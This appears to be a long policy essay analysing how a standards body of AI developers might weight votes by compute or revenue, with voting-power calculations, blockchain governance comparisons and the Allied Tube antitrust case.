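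Counting the chips that each developer uses would be fairer, but most developers don't publish the figures. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its total capacity over several years, measured in electrical power. It had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100 equivalents. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, mainly because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. These are 90 percent intervals, and they overlap so much that outsiders can't be sure which company had more.

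The estimate for Anthropic relies partly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. But Anthropic would have about 1.8 times as many votes relative to OpenAI if the body measured power instead of spending.

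Auditors with access to cloud invoices, chip deliveries and electricity meters could do much better than this. They would still need a rule for chips that one member rents to another, because both companies might count them. SpaceX, for example, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, so Google's invoices would be used as evidence for how many votes Anthropic, its rival, should get.

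The body could instead count the operations that a developer uses to train its models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* how to do this for a single model. It says developers should count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and leave out discarded versions of the model and calculations repeated only to save memory. It accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent.

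The brief accepts two ways of counting. A developer can put the model's design and training settings into a formula, which is more precise, or multiply the chip-days used by the chips' peak speed. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 100 days. At the peak speed for 8-bit operations, about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> per second, the second method gives

10,000 × 100 × 86,400 × 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

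If the chips actually average 40 percent of their peak speed, an exact count gives only 6.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

### When a bigger number is better

The Forum wrote its recommendations for laws that apply safety rules to models above a compute threshold. A developer that wants to avoid such rules has a reason to report a low number. If the threshold were 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the developer in the example would prefer the exact count, which puts its model below it. If compute determined votes, the developer would prefer the chip-day method, which gives it 2.5 times as much weight.

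The brief also excludes repeated calculations and discarded versions. This is sensible if compute is a proxy for a model's abilities, and it keeps more models below a threshold. If votes were weighted by compute, developers would have a reason to argue that failed experiments should count.

Small errors also matter more in a vote than under a threshold, where a 5 percent error makes no difference to a model far above or below the cutoff. If a member with 49 of 100 units of compute overstated its own by 5 percent, it would appear to have 51.45 of 102.45 units, or 50.2 percent, enough to pass standards alone.

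A developer could also raise its total without lying, by training a model it doesn't need. An auditor could confirm that the operations took place but would find it hard to prove that they had no purpose. Counting chips instead of operations avoids this, although a developer might then keep old chips running just for the extra votes.

Using the same reported compute figure to allocate votes and to decide which rules apply would help somewhat, because a developer that exaggerated its compute to get votes might bring itself under stricter rules. It wouldn't restrain the largest developers, whose models would be far above any threshold. Membership fees proportional to reported compute would give them some reason not to exaggerate.

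### Is revenue easier to check?

Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish audited accounts, and overstating revenue in them can lead to prosecution. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's figures became fully public only when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. Outsiders already had a close figure for its 2025 revenue, since Epoch AI had been using a reported $4.5 billion and the actual figure was nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026).

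OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13 billion. In late October, Forlini's *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (2026) was still describing what OpenAI's finances would "likely" show. Google has published audited accounts for years, but they cover the whole company, and it is hard to tell how much of its advertising income comes from AI.

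Two companies can also honestly account for the same kind of sale differently. When a customer buys access to Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only the 20 percent that it received from Microsoft's sales of its models. If votes were weighted by revenue, Anthropic would therefore have received five times as many votes as OpenAI for a $100 cloud sale. The standards body would need its own definition of AI revenue and an auditor to apply it.

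Members could also inflate each other's revenue. If two developers each bought $1 billion of services from the other, each would add $1 billion to the revenue that determines its voting weight, at little net cost. The body could exclude sales between members, but members could route the purchases through a non-member.

### What a standards body could publish

A body of AI developers could publish each member's weight and how auditors calculated it, along with each vote, its date, and the member's written reason for it. Outsiders could compare those reasons with the member's other votes and public promises. If weights were based on compute, some members might object to publishing them. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity, so anyone could use the published weights to calculate every other member's compute.

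Trades would be hard to detect even with complete voting records. Liu and colleagues could compare thousands of voters choosing among hundreds of candidates, whereas a standards body might hold 20 votes a year among a dozen members. If two members each independently support 90 percent of proposals, they will agree 82 percent of the time without any deal. A trade might also leave no trace in the votes, for example if a member softened a draft in return for a favour and everyone then voted for the draft.

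The most valuable favours would probably be in cloud contracts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. A discount of a hundredth of a percent would be worth $80 million, more than the $50 million a year that the test in the earlier example would cost. The body could require members to list their contracts and shareholdings in one another, which would at least show who was in a position to offer such a favour. But cloud companies give large customers discounts for many reasons, and an auditor who saw the price would still have to guess whether a vote was one of those reasons.

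## Who would hold the power if compute or revenue set the votes?

Even if auditors could settle every figure, the choice of measure would strongly affect who controlled the body. If votes followed the chips that each company owns, Google would be by far the strongest member. If they followed the chips that each developer uses, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could pass standards together. If they followed AI revenue, Anthropic could probably block any proposal that needed two-thirds of the votes. The figures also change so fast that a ranking might not last a year.

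### How weight differs from power

Suppose that developers A, B, C and D have 35, 30, 25 and 10 percent of the votes, and that a standard needs 51 percent to pass. Any two of A, B and C can pass a standard, since even the smallest pair, B and C, has 55 percent. D's votes never change the result, because adding them to any one of the others gives at most 45 percent. A, B and C therefore have equal power, and D has none despite holding a tenth of the votes.

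If a standard needs 67 percent, no pair can pass it, because even A and B together have only 65. A has a veto, because the other three together also have only 65. D's vote now matters, because A and B need two more points and either C or D can supply them.

A voting power index puts numbers on this. The Banzhaf index starts from every group of members whose combined votes reach the quota. A member is critical to such a group if the group would fall below the quota without it. If *η<sub>i</sub>* is the number of winning groups to which member *i* is critical, its share of the power is

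*β<sub>i</sub>* = *η<sub>i</sub>* / (*η*<sub>1</sub> + *η*<sub>2</sub> + … + *η<sub>n</sub>*).

With a quota of 67, there are four winning groups:

| Winning group | Votes (%) | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 90 | A, B, C |
| A, B, D | 75 | A, B, D |
| A, C, D | 70 | A, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | A |

Of the ten times a member is critical, A accounts for four and B, C and D for two each, so A has 40 percent of the power and the others have 20 percent each. With a quota of 51, A, B and C are each critical to four groups and D to none, so A, B and C each have a third of the power. Raising the quota therefore gave more power to A, the largest member, and D, the smallest, and less to B and C.

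The index treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely. Real developers have allies and habits, and a member with no power by this measure might still persuade others. But if the index gives a member zero power, that member's vote can't change the outcome, however the others vote.

### If votes followed chips owned

Epoch AI's estimates of who owns computing capacity run to the end of 2025 and are in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. They put Google at 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) puts Microsoft at just under 3.5 million, Amazon at roughly 2.5 million and Meta at 2.25 million. SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX and formerly a separate company called xAI, had about 550,000 in its two Memphis data centres, according to Epoch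 AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

The table shows what would happen if these companies formed a body with OpenAI and Anthropic. A simple majority means more than half of the votes.

| Member | H100 equivalents owned (millions) | Votes (%) | Power at a simple majority (%) | Power at two-thirds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 36.2 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 25.4 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
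| Amazon | 2.5 | 18.1 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 16.3 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | almost none | about 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | almost none | about 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a simple majority decides, Google can pass a proposal with the support of any one of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, but those three can outvote Google only if they all agree. Google therefore has half of the power with little more than a third of the votes. If a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, Google can veto it but needs any two of the other three companies to pass it.

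Google might not have the veto, which requires more than a third of the votes. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of Google's own chips, which make up most of its total, at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100 equivalents. At the low end, Google would have about 32 percent of the votes.

Admitting new members could have the same effect. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, or about 1 million H100 equivalents, but doesn't break this down by developer. If they all joined and voted as one, Google would keep its veto with 34 percent. If Oracle, which owns slightly more than 1 million H100 equivalents, joined too, Google's share would fall to about 32 percent and it would lose its veto.

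The Chinese developers would have about 7 percent of the votes between them before Oracle joined, and that share understates their importance to a safety standard. Epoch AI's count leaves out smuggled chips and computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI also describes open models such as DeepSeek's as not far behind the leaders in quality. A body weighted by compute would give very few votes to developers that build capable models with little compute.

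### If votes followed compute used

The voting body would be very different if votes were weighted by the chips developers use, including rented ones. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of that use at the end of 2025 for five American developers, covering research, training and running models for customers.

| Member | H100 equivalents used (millions) | 90% range (millions) | Votes (%) | Power at a simple majority (%) | Power at two-thirds (%) |
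|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.25–2.19 | 28.4 | 28.6 | 27.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.01–2.55 | 25.8 | 28.6 | 27.3 |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.84–1.72 | 19.4 | 14.3 | 18.2 |
| Meta | 0.996 | 0.61–1.64 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 18.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.55–0.70 | 10.0 | 14.3 | 9.1 |

OpenAI goes from having no votes to having the most. Google's share of the votes drops by ten percentage points, because only DeepMind's part of its chips counts. Microsoft and Amazon are missing because Epoch AI has no good estimate of how much compute their own AI research teams use.

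OpenAI and DeepMind are the only two members that can pass a standard by simple majority without a third. If they disagree, either can win with any two of the other three members, so SpaceXAI is as useful an ally as Anthropic, which has nearly twice as many votes. If a standard needs two-thirds of the votes, no member can block it alone. OpenAI and DeepMind together then still need Anthropic or Meta. SpaceXAI's vote can change the result only when either OpenAI or DeepMind opposes the standard, because the other then needs all three remaining members to pass it.

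These results use the middle estimates, and DeepMind's true figure could change them substantially. If DeepMind's figure were at the bottom of its range and the others were unchanged, DeepMind and OpenAI together would fall just short of a majority, and OpenAI and Anthropic would become the only pair that could pass a standard. If it were at the top, DeepMind would have 36 percent of the votes, enough to block a standard under a two-thirds rule.

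### If votes followed AI revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company filing cited in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI told investors that its revenue was $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which relied on a person familiar with the matter.

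Google's AI revenue for the quarter is unknown, and it would matter a great deal in a body made up of the three founders. The table shows results for four possible values. Each cell in the last three columns gives figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in that order.

| Google's AI revenue ($bn) | Votes (%) | Power at a simple majority (%) | Power at two-thirds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59 / 34 / 7 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
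| 5 | 53 / 31 / 16 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 20 / 20 |
| 10 | 46 / 27 / 27 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 60 / 20 / 20 |
| 20 | 36 / 21 / 43 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 50 / 0 / 50 |

Under a simple-majority rule, Anthropic could pass standards alone if Google earned less than $7 billion from AI. If Google earned between $7 billion and $27 billion, any two of the founders could pass one together, and above $27 billion Google could pass one alone. Under a two-thirds rule, OpenAI's power falls from half to nothing as Google's revenue grows, although OpenAI's revenue is the same in every row.

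Under a two-thirds threshold, Anthropic has a veto in all four rows and would lose it only if Google earned $24 billion or more a quarter, which seems unlikely. Epoch AI researchers You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August. Anthropic and OpenAI had about $105 billion of it. That left at most $95 billion for all other companies, or about $24 billion a quarter, and Google can have had only part of that. However, a body that counted advertising on AI-generated search results as AI revenue might reach a much higher figure for Google.

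OpenAI's revenue is uncertain too. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that its annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* gives about $50 billion both around that date and at the end of November. The two figures may use different definitions of revenue. The higher figure works out to about $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than Anthropic's third-quarter result, while the lower one works out to about $12.5 billion, well below it.

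With the same three founders and a two-thirds quota, each measure puts a different company in the best position. (DeepMind's compute counts as Google's here.)

| Measure | Google's power (%) | OpenAI's power (%) | Anthropic's power (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned, end of 2025 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute used, end of 2025 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| AI revenue, third quarter of 2026, if Google's was $10 billion | 20 | 20 | 60 |

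Anthropic would be powerless if compute set the votes but would hold a veto if revenue did. By compute used, it has 26 percent of the three founders' votes and can't reach two-thirds with either partner, while OpenAI and DeepMind together have 74 percent. Part of the difference arises because the revenue figures are more recent and Anthropic grew very quickly in 2026. But the founders would know roughly where each of them stood on each measure before choosing one, so in arguing over the measure they would be arguing over who wins later.

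### Who would vote the rented chips?

Colossus 2, one of the Memphis data centres, had about 1.475 million H100 equivalents in November 2026. SpaceXAI owns the chips, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection as users along with SpaceXAI. The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates did not include Reflection or Cursor, which makes coding software.

There is a reasonable case for giving these chips' votes to either the owner or the users. A developer decides what to train on the chips it rents, and a safety standard would govern those decisions. The cloud company pays for the hardware and could decline to renew the lease, so it has some control over how the chips are used. It also has a better claim than the exchanges that voted on Steem, since it owns its chips.

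But giving the votes to the owner of the chips would often give a developer's votes to its competitor. Epoch AI reports that, according to Google, about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves Anthropic as well as Google's own business customers. If Google voted all of this compute, Anthropic would add to Google's votes by training more models on Google's chips.

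If the votes went to the user instead, companies could transfer them by leasing compute. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The table moves only Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic and otherwise keeps the end-2025 figures.

| Member | Votes before (%) | Votes after (%) | Power at a simple majority before (%) | Power at a simple majority after (%) |
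|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4 | 28.4 | 28.6 | 33.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8 | 25.8 | 28.6 | 33.3 |
| Anthropic | 19.4 | 24.3 | 14.3 | 33.3 |
| Meta | 16.3 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0 | 5.1 | 14.3 | 0 |

Moving 5 percent of the votes more than doubles Anthropic's power. Any two of the top three can now pass a standard, and Meta loses all of its power because of a contract between two other companies. Anthropic and DeepMind together have only 50.2 percent after the lease, so a very small change in the shares could change the result. The estimates are far too rough to show that this would have happened. Even with accurate figures, members would still face sudden shifts in power like these.

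Some capacity is even harder to assign to one company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own computers and sells access to the models. Epoch AI leaves these computers out of OpenAI's total but includes similar ones in Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for the computers on which cloud companies sell its models. Counting Microsoft's computers could add up to about 25 percent to OpenAI's compute. The full 25 percent would raise OpenAI to 33.2 percent of the votes, just below the third it would need for a veto. Since April 2026 OpenAI has received no share of the income from Microsoft's sales, so it would have a weaker claim to these votes than before.

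### Would investors vote with the companies they own?

Power also depends on who votes together. Amazon and Google are the obvious candidates for a bloc with Anthropic, since both own part of it. They also rent it chips, resell its models and sell AI that competes with it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

If DeepMind and Anthropic always voted alike, they would have 45 percent of the votes, based on compute used at the end of 2025. Under a simple majority rule, they could pass a standard with the support of any one of OpenAI, Meta or SpaceXAI. They would hold half of the voting power, compared with a combined 43 percent if they voted independently. OpenAI would lose the most power, falling from 29 to 17 percent, even though its share of the votes would stay the same. If a standard needed two-thirds of the votes, DeepMind and Anthropic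 could block it together, which neither could do alone.

SpaceX, which rents computers to both companies, could make the bloc larger. Together, the three used 55 percent of the five developers' compute. If votes were weighted by chips owned, Google and Amazon alone would have 54 percent of the vote.

The terms of the investments make automatic bloc voting less likely. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.7 percent and Google's at 13.7 percent. Amazon could raise its stake to 23.8 percent by converting the rest of its loans into shares. But these shares generally carry no votes, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* reports that a company belonging to the founders would have 50.1 percent of the voting power. Google therefore can't decide how Anthropic votes on a standard by outvoting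 its leaders.

Google also still has reasons to compete with Anthropic despite owning 13.7 percent of it. If a standard reduced Anthropic's value by $1 billion but brought Google $200 million of extra profit, Google would lose $137 million through its shares and still gain $63 million overall.

Google has other ways to influence Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of Anthropic's funding depend on revenue targets. A standard that delayed a new model might put those targets at risk, so Anthropic would have a reason to vote against it even if Google never raised the subject. This influence pushes towards weaker standards, and it would remain even if Google sold all its shares in Anthropic.

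The investments also link too many companies to divide them into separate blocs. Technopolis News lists seven suppliers that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares, including $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia. Microsoft, also on the list, is one of OpenAI's main cloud suppliers. If the body grouped companies by every financial tie, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI would all be in the same bloc. Watching for pairs that repeatedly vote together against their apparent interests makes more sense.

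### How fast would the weights change?

If compute set the votes, a developer would lose voting share unless its compute grew as fast as the world's total. That total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A developer that only doubled its compute in a year would lose about 40 percent of its share.

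Anthropic has been gaining on OpenAI in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, a little over half of OpenAI's total, and that its share had risen to about two-thirds of OpenAI's total a year later. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You finds that OpenAI's compute spending grows more slowly, at about threefold a year.

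Suppose that Anthropic's compute quadrupled every year from the end of 2025 while the other four developers' compute tripled. Anthropic's vote share would rise from 19 percent to 24 percent after one year and 30 percent after two. It would gain a veto under a two-thirds rule in mid-2028 and a majority at the end of 2030. This is not a forecast, because spending doesn't translate exactly into chips, the other developers' growth rates are not known, and Epoch AI doubts that such growth can continue for long when the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. But a seemingly small difference in growth rates is enough to give one member control within five years.

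A company can also gain power suddenly. In the ownership table, SpaceXAI has no power with 550,000 H100 equivalents, and under a two-thirds threshold it would still have none with 900,000. Slightly above 1 million, it could complete a winning group with Google and Microsoft, and it would have about 5 percent of the power. Colossus 2 alone passed that level during 2026, although the other companies were building too. *SpaceX Might Build More AI Compute In 18 Months Than Google Has* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that SpaceX now says it intends to build more data centres than Google within 18 months. If it came anywhere close, SpaceXAI could go from having no power under the end-2025 figures to being one of the two largest members.

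Revenue shares have moved even faster. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was earning at a rate of $9 billion a year, about 30 percent of the combined total for Anthropic and OpenAI. By the end of July 2026, its rate was $65 billion, about 62 percent of the total, according to You and Bye. The change may have slowed since. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent, down from 144 percent in the second, and OpenAI's grew nearly 50 percent, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

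With growth like this, the date of the count can matter as much as the measure. If the Authority opened in January 2027 and used the last year with complete accounts, it would count revenue from 2025, when OpenAI earned almost three times as much as Anthropic. OpenAI would then have 74 percent of the two companies' combined votes. Based on third-quarter revenue, it would have 37 percent. Recalculating every quarter would keep the weights current, but members might then delay a vote until their next figures came in, or rush one through before a rival's data centre opened.

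EOSIO's block producers also gain votes over time by staking what the chain pays them, but much more slowly. A producer that staked all of the 833 EOS a day that Huobi's seat earned in 2018 would add about 304,000 tokens in the first year and, at the same rate of pay, another 304,000 in the second. An AI developer's growth compounds, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, which help produce better models. A developer that quadruples its compute every year adds 3 units in the first year for each unit it started with, and 12 in the second.

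The producers' pay depends on winning elections, though, so unhappy voters can stop a producer's stake from growing by voting it out. The members of a standards body could not do the same to a developer whose customers and investors kept paying for more chips.

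## Is there a good case for giving larger developers more votes?

Other members might accept a fast-growing developer's rising share of the votes if larger developers had a good claim to more influence. The four main arguments for weighting votes by size are that it stops people from voting repeatedly under false names, that large members have the most to lose, that they know more, and that they won't take part otherwise. The last is the strongest for AI developers. It supports protecting large developers from being constantly outvoted, but that protection doesn't require votes in proportion to compute or revenue.

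### False identities and packed meetings

A blockchain can't give each person one vote, because its software can't tell people apart. Anyone can open a thousand accounts and vote a thousand times (a Sybil attack). *Blockchains should not be democracies* points out that preventing this would take a globally trusted organisation to confirm identities, and that none exists. Counting coins avoids the problem, because splitting 1,000 coins across 1,000 accounts doesn't change their total weight. Buterin, in *Proof of Stake*, a collection of his essays, treats this as a real merit of coin voting. If 10 million coins back a proposal, nobody can dismiss the result as the work of fake accounts.

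AI developers are much easier to count than blockchain users. A frontier developer has staff, registered owners and a model that other people can test. A standards body could treat all companies under common control as one member, so Google and Google DeepMind would share one vote. Partial ownership would cause some disputes, but a dozen members could settle those case by case.

But checking identities doesn't stop members from recruiting allies. In 1980, a maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls, asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve its product. Almost all conduit sold at the time was steel. The association, a private American body that then had more than 31,500 members, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. One of its professional panels approved the plastic, which left the decision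 to a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the steel companies then recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including employees of divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, the other members favoured the plastic by 390 to 164.

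The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, or about $435 per vote. The association's board rejected an appeal because the companies had got around its rules without breaking any. A jury nevertheless found Allied Tube liable under antitrust law and awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, to be tripled. Allied Tube argued that it was immune because it was trying to influence the governments that adopt the code. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument 7–2 and said that following the association's rules did not by itself make the company's conduct lawful.

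The same tactic could work in an AI body with equal votes. Suppose the body has 12 members, and 13 start-ups join at the urging of a cloud company they depend on. The start-ups would outnumber the original members. If votes were weighted by compute and the start-ups together had 1 percent of the total compute, they would make almost no difference.

But size-weighted votes would have been even worse for the plastic manufacturer. With votes in proportion to sales, the steel companies would have had a large majority without recruiting anyone. Under the existing rules, the association approved plastic conduit for buildings of less than three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. (The steel companies' safety concerns weren't pure pretence. There was a scientific basis for fearing that burning plastic might give off toxic fumes, and the jury found that Allied Tube genuinely believed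 the product was unsafe.)

Entry rules would be a simpler defence for an AI body. If each member must have trained a highly capable model, nobody can create new members for $435 each. The body could also make new members wait before voting, as Hive does with newly staked coins. Existing members might use strict entry rules to keep out competitors, which is close to what Cohere already fears. Someone independent of them would therefore need to decide who qualifies.

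### Do members with the most to lose vote well?

Daniel Larimer founded BitShares, an early delegated proof-of-stake (DPoS) chain. His *The most Decentralized Proof of Stake (POS) system* (2015) gave the basic argument for voting by stake, which is that people who own part of a system have a financial interest in protecting it, and that an attacker would have to spend heavily to buy a large share.

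A year later he no longer thought ownership was enough. In *The Benefits of Proof of Work*, Larimer (2016) wrote that most BitShares holders ignored elections and sold their coins if they disliked the result. He proposed giving more power to holders who promised to keep their coins for months or years, because such a promise puts the voter's money at future risk, while having held coins in the past does not. While at Block.one he went further and suggested that only tokens in long-term staking contracts should carry votes, according to FXStreet's *EOS developer makes blockchain governance proposal*.

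Larimer also foresaw the danger from exchanges, which held a quarter of BitShares' stake and could start voting at any moment. He expected that requiring voters to lock up their coins for a long time would deter exchanges, because they couldn't do that and also guarantee withdrawals on demand. The requirement didn't deter the three exchanges that voted on Steem four years later.

Buterin objects that coin holders are accountable only as a group. If a bad decision halves a token's price, those who opposed it lose as much per token as those who voted for it. Suppose 1,000 people hold one token each, a bad proposal would cost each of them $100, and each vote has a 1 percent chance of deciding the result. Voting for the proposal costs a holder $1 in expected losses and costs the other holders $999 combined. Anyone who would gain more than $1 from supporting it has a selfish reason to do so.

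This matters less for a very large holder, who would bear much of the loss. But Buterin also points out that a voter can get votes without the financial risk of owning the tokens. Someone can deposit one cryptocurrency as security, borrow another, vote with the borrowed tokens and then return them. If the vote makes those tokens worthless, the lender, not the borrower, bears the loss.

Vitalik Buterin also argues that coin voting shuts out people who use a blockchain without owning much of its currency. They may want low fees, while coin holders want the coin's price to be high, even if that comes from overcharging users. Coin voting also doesn't favour better-informed opinions. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reports that he still considers the method inefficient and easy to capture.

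In one respect, AI developers' data centres would be a better guarantee of responsible voting than tokens, because a developer can't vote for a bad standard and sell its data centres the next day. If a serious accident led governments to restrict AI, the largest developers would probably lose the most.

But developers would not have pledged their chips as security. On Ethereum and similar chains, the operators who check blocks can lose part of their stake if they misbehave, as Brookings' *The hidden danger of re-centralization in blockchain platforms* explains. A developer that voted for a weak standard would keep its chips and could still use them or rent them out. It would lose money only if the weak standard led to an accident and customers, courts or governments then reacted.

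Even then, it would bear only part of the damage. Suppose a safety test would cost the industry $200 million a year and prevent accidents that would otherwise cost developers an average of $100 million a year and everyone else $900 million. The test is worth having. But if developers share both its cost and their losses from accidents in proportion to their size, one with half the market would pay $100 million to avoid a $50 million loss, and one with 5 percent would pay $10 million to avoid a $5 million loss. Both have a reason to vote against the test, so moving votes from one to the other would not change the result.

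Large developers are more likely to support the test if it costs every developer the same amount. If ten developers each pay $20 million, one with 40 percent of the market avoids $40 million in losses and votes yes, while one with 5 percent avoids only $5 million and votes no. Extra votes for the larger developer would then help pass a good standard. But an equal charge would hurt smaller rivals most, so the larger developer might support the test even if the test prevented no accidents. Outsiders couldn't tell from its vote whether it wanted to avoid losses or hurt its rivals.

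The body could create a real stake by asking developers to deposit money that they would lose after an accident. Buterin suggests a harsher version for blockchains, in which users who reject a ruinous decision copy the chain and destroy the coins used to vote for it. An AI body would need an outside judge to decide whether a standard had contributed to an accident. If the body also weighted votes by deposit, a small developer could get more votes than a large one by putting more money at risk.

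### How much is better knowledge worth?

Large developers may also know more about the risks. They can study the most capable models before anyone else, and they can afford more safety researchers. Even if this makes them better judges, it doesn't follow that votes should be proportional to compute.

In 1982 the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights for a group choosing between two options. They assumed that all voters want the same outcome and reach their judgements independently. If the two options are equally likely to be correct and mistakes in either direction are equally bad, a voter who is right with probability *p* should have the weight

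*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Suppose a proposed standard is equally likely to be good or bad, and voters judge it independently. A voter who is right 90 percent of the time is nine times as likely to support the standard if it is good as if it is bad. For a voter who is right 60 percent of the time, the figure is 1.5. The group can combine the evidence by multiplying these numbers. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the group can add up votes weighted by these logarithms.

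The formula gives the better voter a weight of 2.20 and the weaker voter 0.41, so one better voter outweighs five weaker ones but not six. The table shows how often a larger developer would have to be right to justify votes in proportion to its size, if the smaller developer is right 60 percent of the time.

| Size of larger developer relative to smaller | How often the larger one must be right |
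|---|---|
| 2 times | 69% |
| 3 times | 77% |
| 5 times | 88% |
| 10 times | 98% |
| 100 times | All but about once in 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> votes |

In the last row, the odds of the larger developer being right are about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 1. At 20 votes a year, it would make one mistake about every 20 quadrillion years.

Differences between the leading developers are much smaller. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. Votes in that ratio would be ideal if SpaceXAI were right 60 percent of the time and OpenAI 76 percent, which is not absurd. But it is only a guess that the developer with more compute has better judgement about safety.

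A wrong guess could make a body's decisions much less reliable. Suppose the body has one large developer and ten small ones, and each small one is right 60 percent of the time. The table shows how often the body would make the right decision by simple majority.

| Votes for the large developer | If it is right 90% of the time | If it is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as the others | 81.4% | 75.3% |
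| 3, against 1 for each of the others | 88.9% | 72.0% |
| A majority of all votes | 90.0% | 60.0% |

Giving the large developer a majority improves decisions by almost nine percentage points if it is the better judge, but makes them 15 points worse if it isn't. A majority is therefore better than equal votes only if members are at least 64 percent sure that the large developer is the better judge. Giving it three votes provides most of the benefit if it is, and makes decisions only about three points worse if it isn't. When members don't know who has the best judgement, a modest advantage is safer than a majority.

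The assumption of shared goals is even more important. If a developer's interests usually conflicted with the public's, it might support the better option only 30 percent of the time. The formula would then give it a weight of −0.85, so the body should count its vote in reverse. Such a developer's expertise would help it find standards that served its own interests. The steel companies presumably knew a lot about conduit, but they had a lot to gain from keeping plastic out.

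Developers are also unlikely to judge fully independently, because they hire from one another and read the same research. If all ten small developers learned the same mistaken idea from one source, their ten votes would contain little more information than one. Counting votes equally would then be less accurate than the table suggests.

A standards body can also use large developers' knowledge without giving them extra votes. The developers could present their evidence to an expert panel, as the conduit makers could have done, and other members could check it. Buterin suggests another approach, in which voters gain or lose influence depending on how their past decisions turned out. This would reward good judgement directly, but it might take years to learn whether a safety standard had worked.

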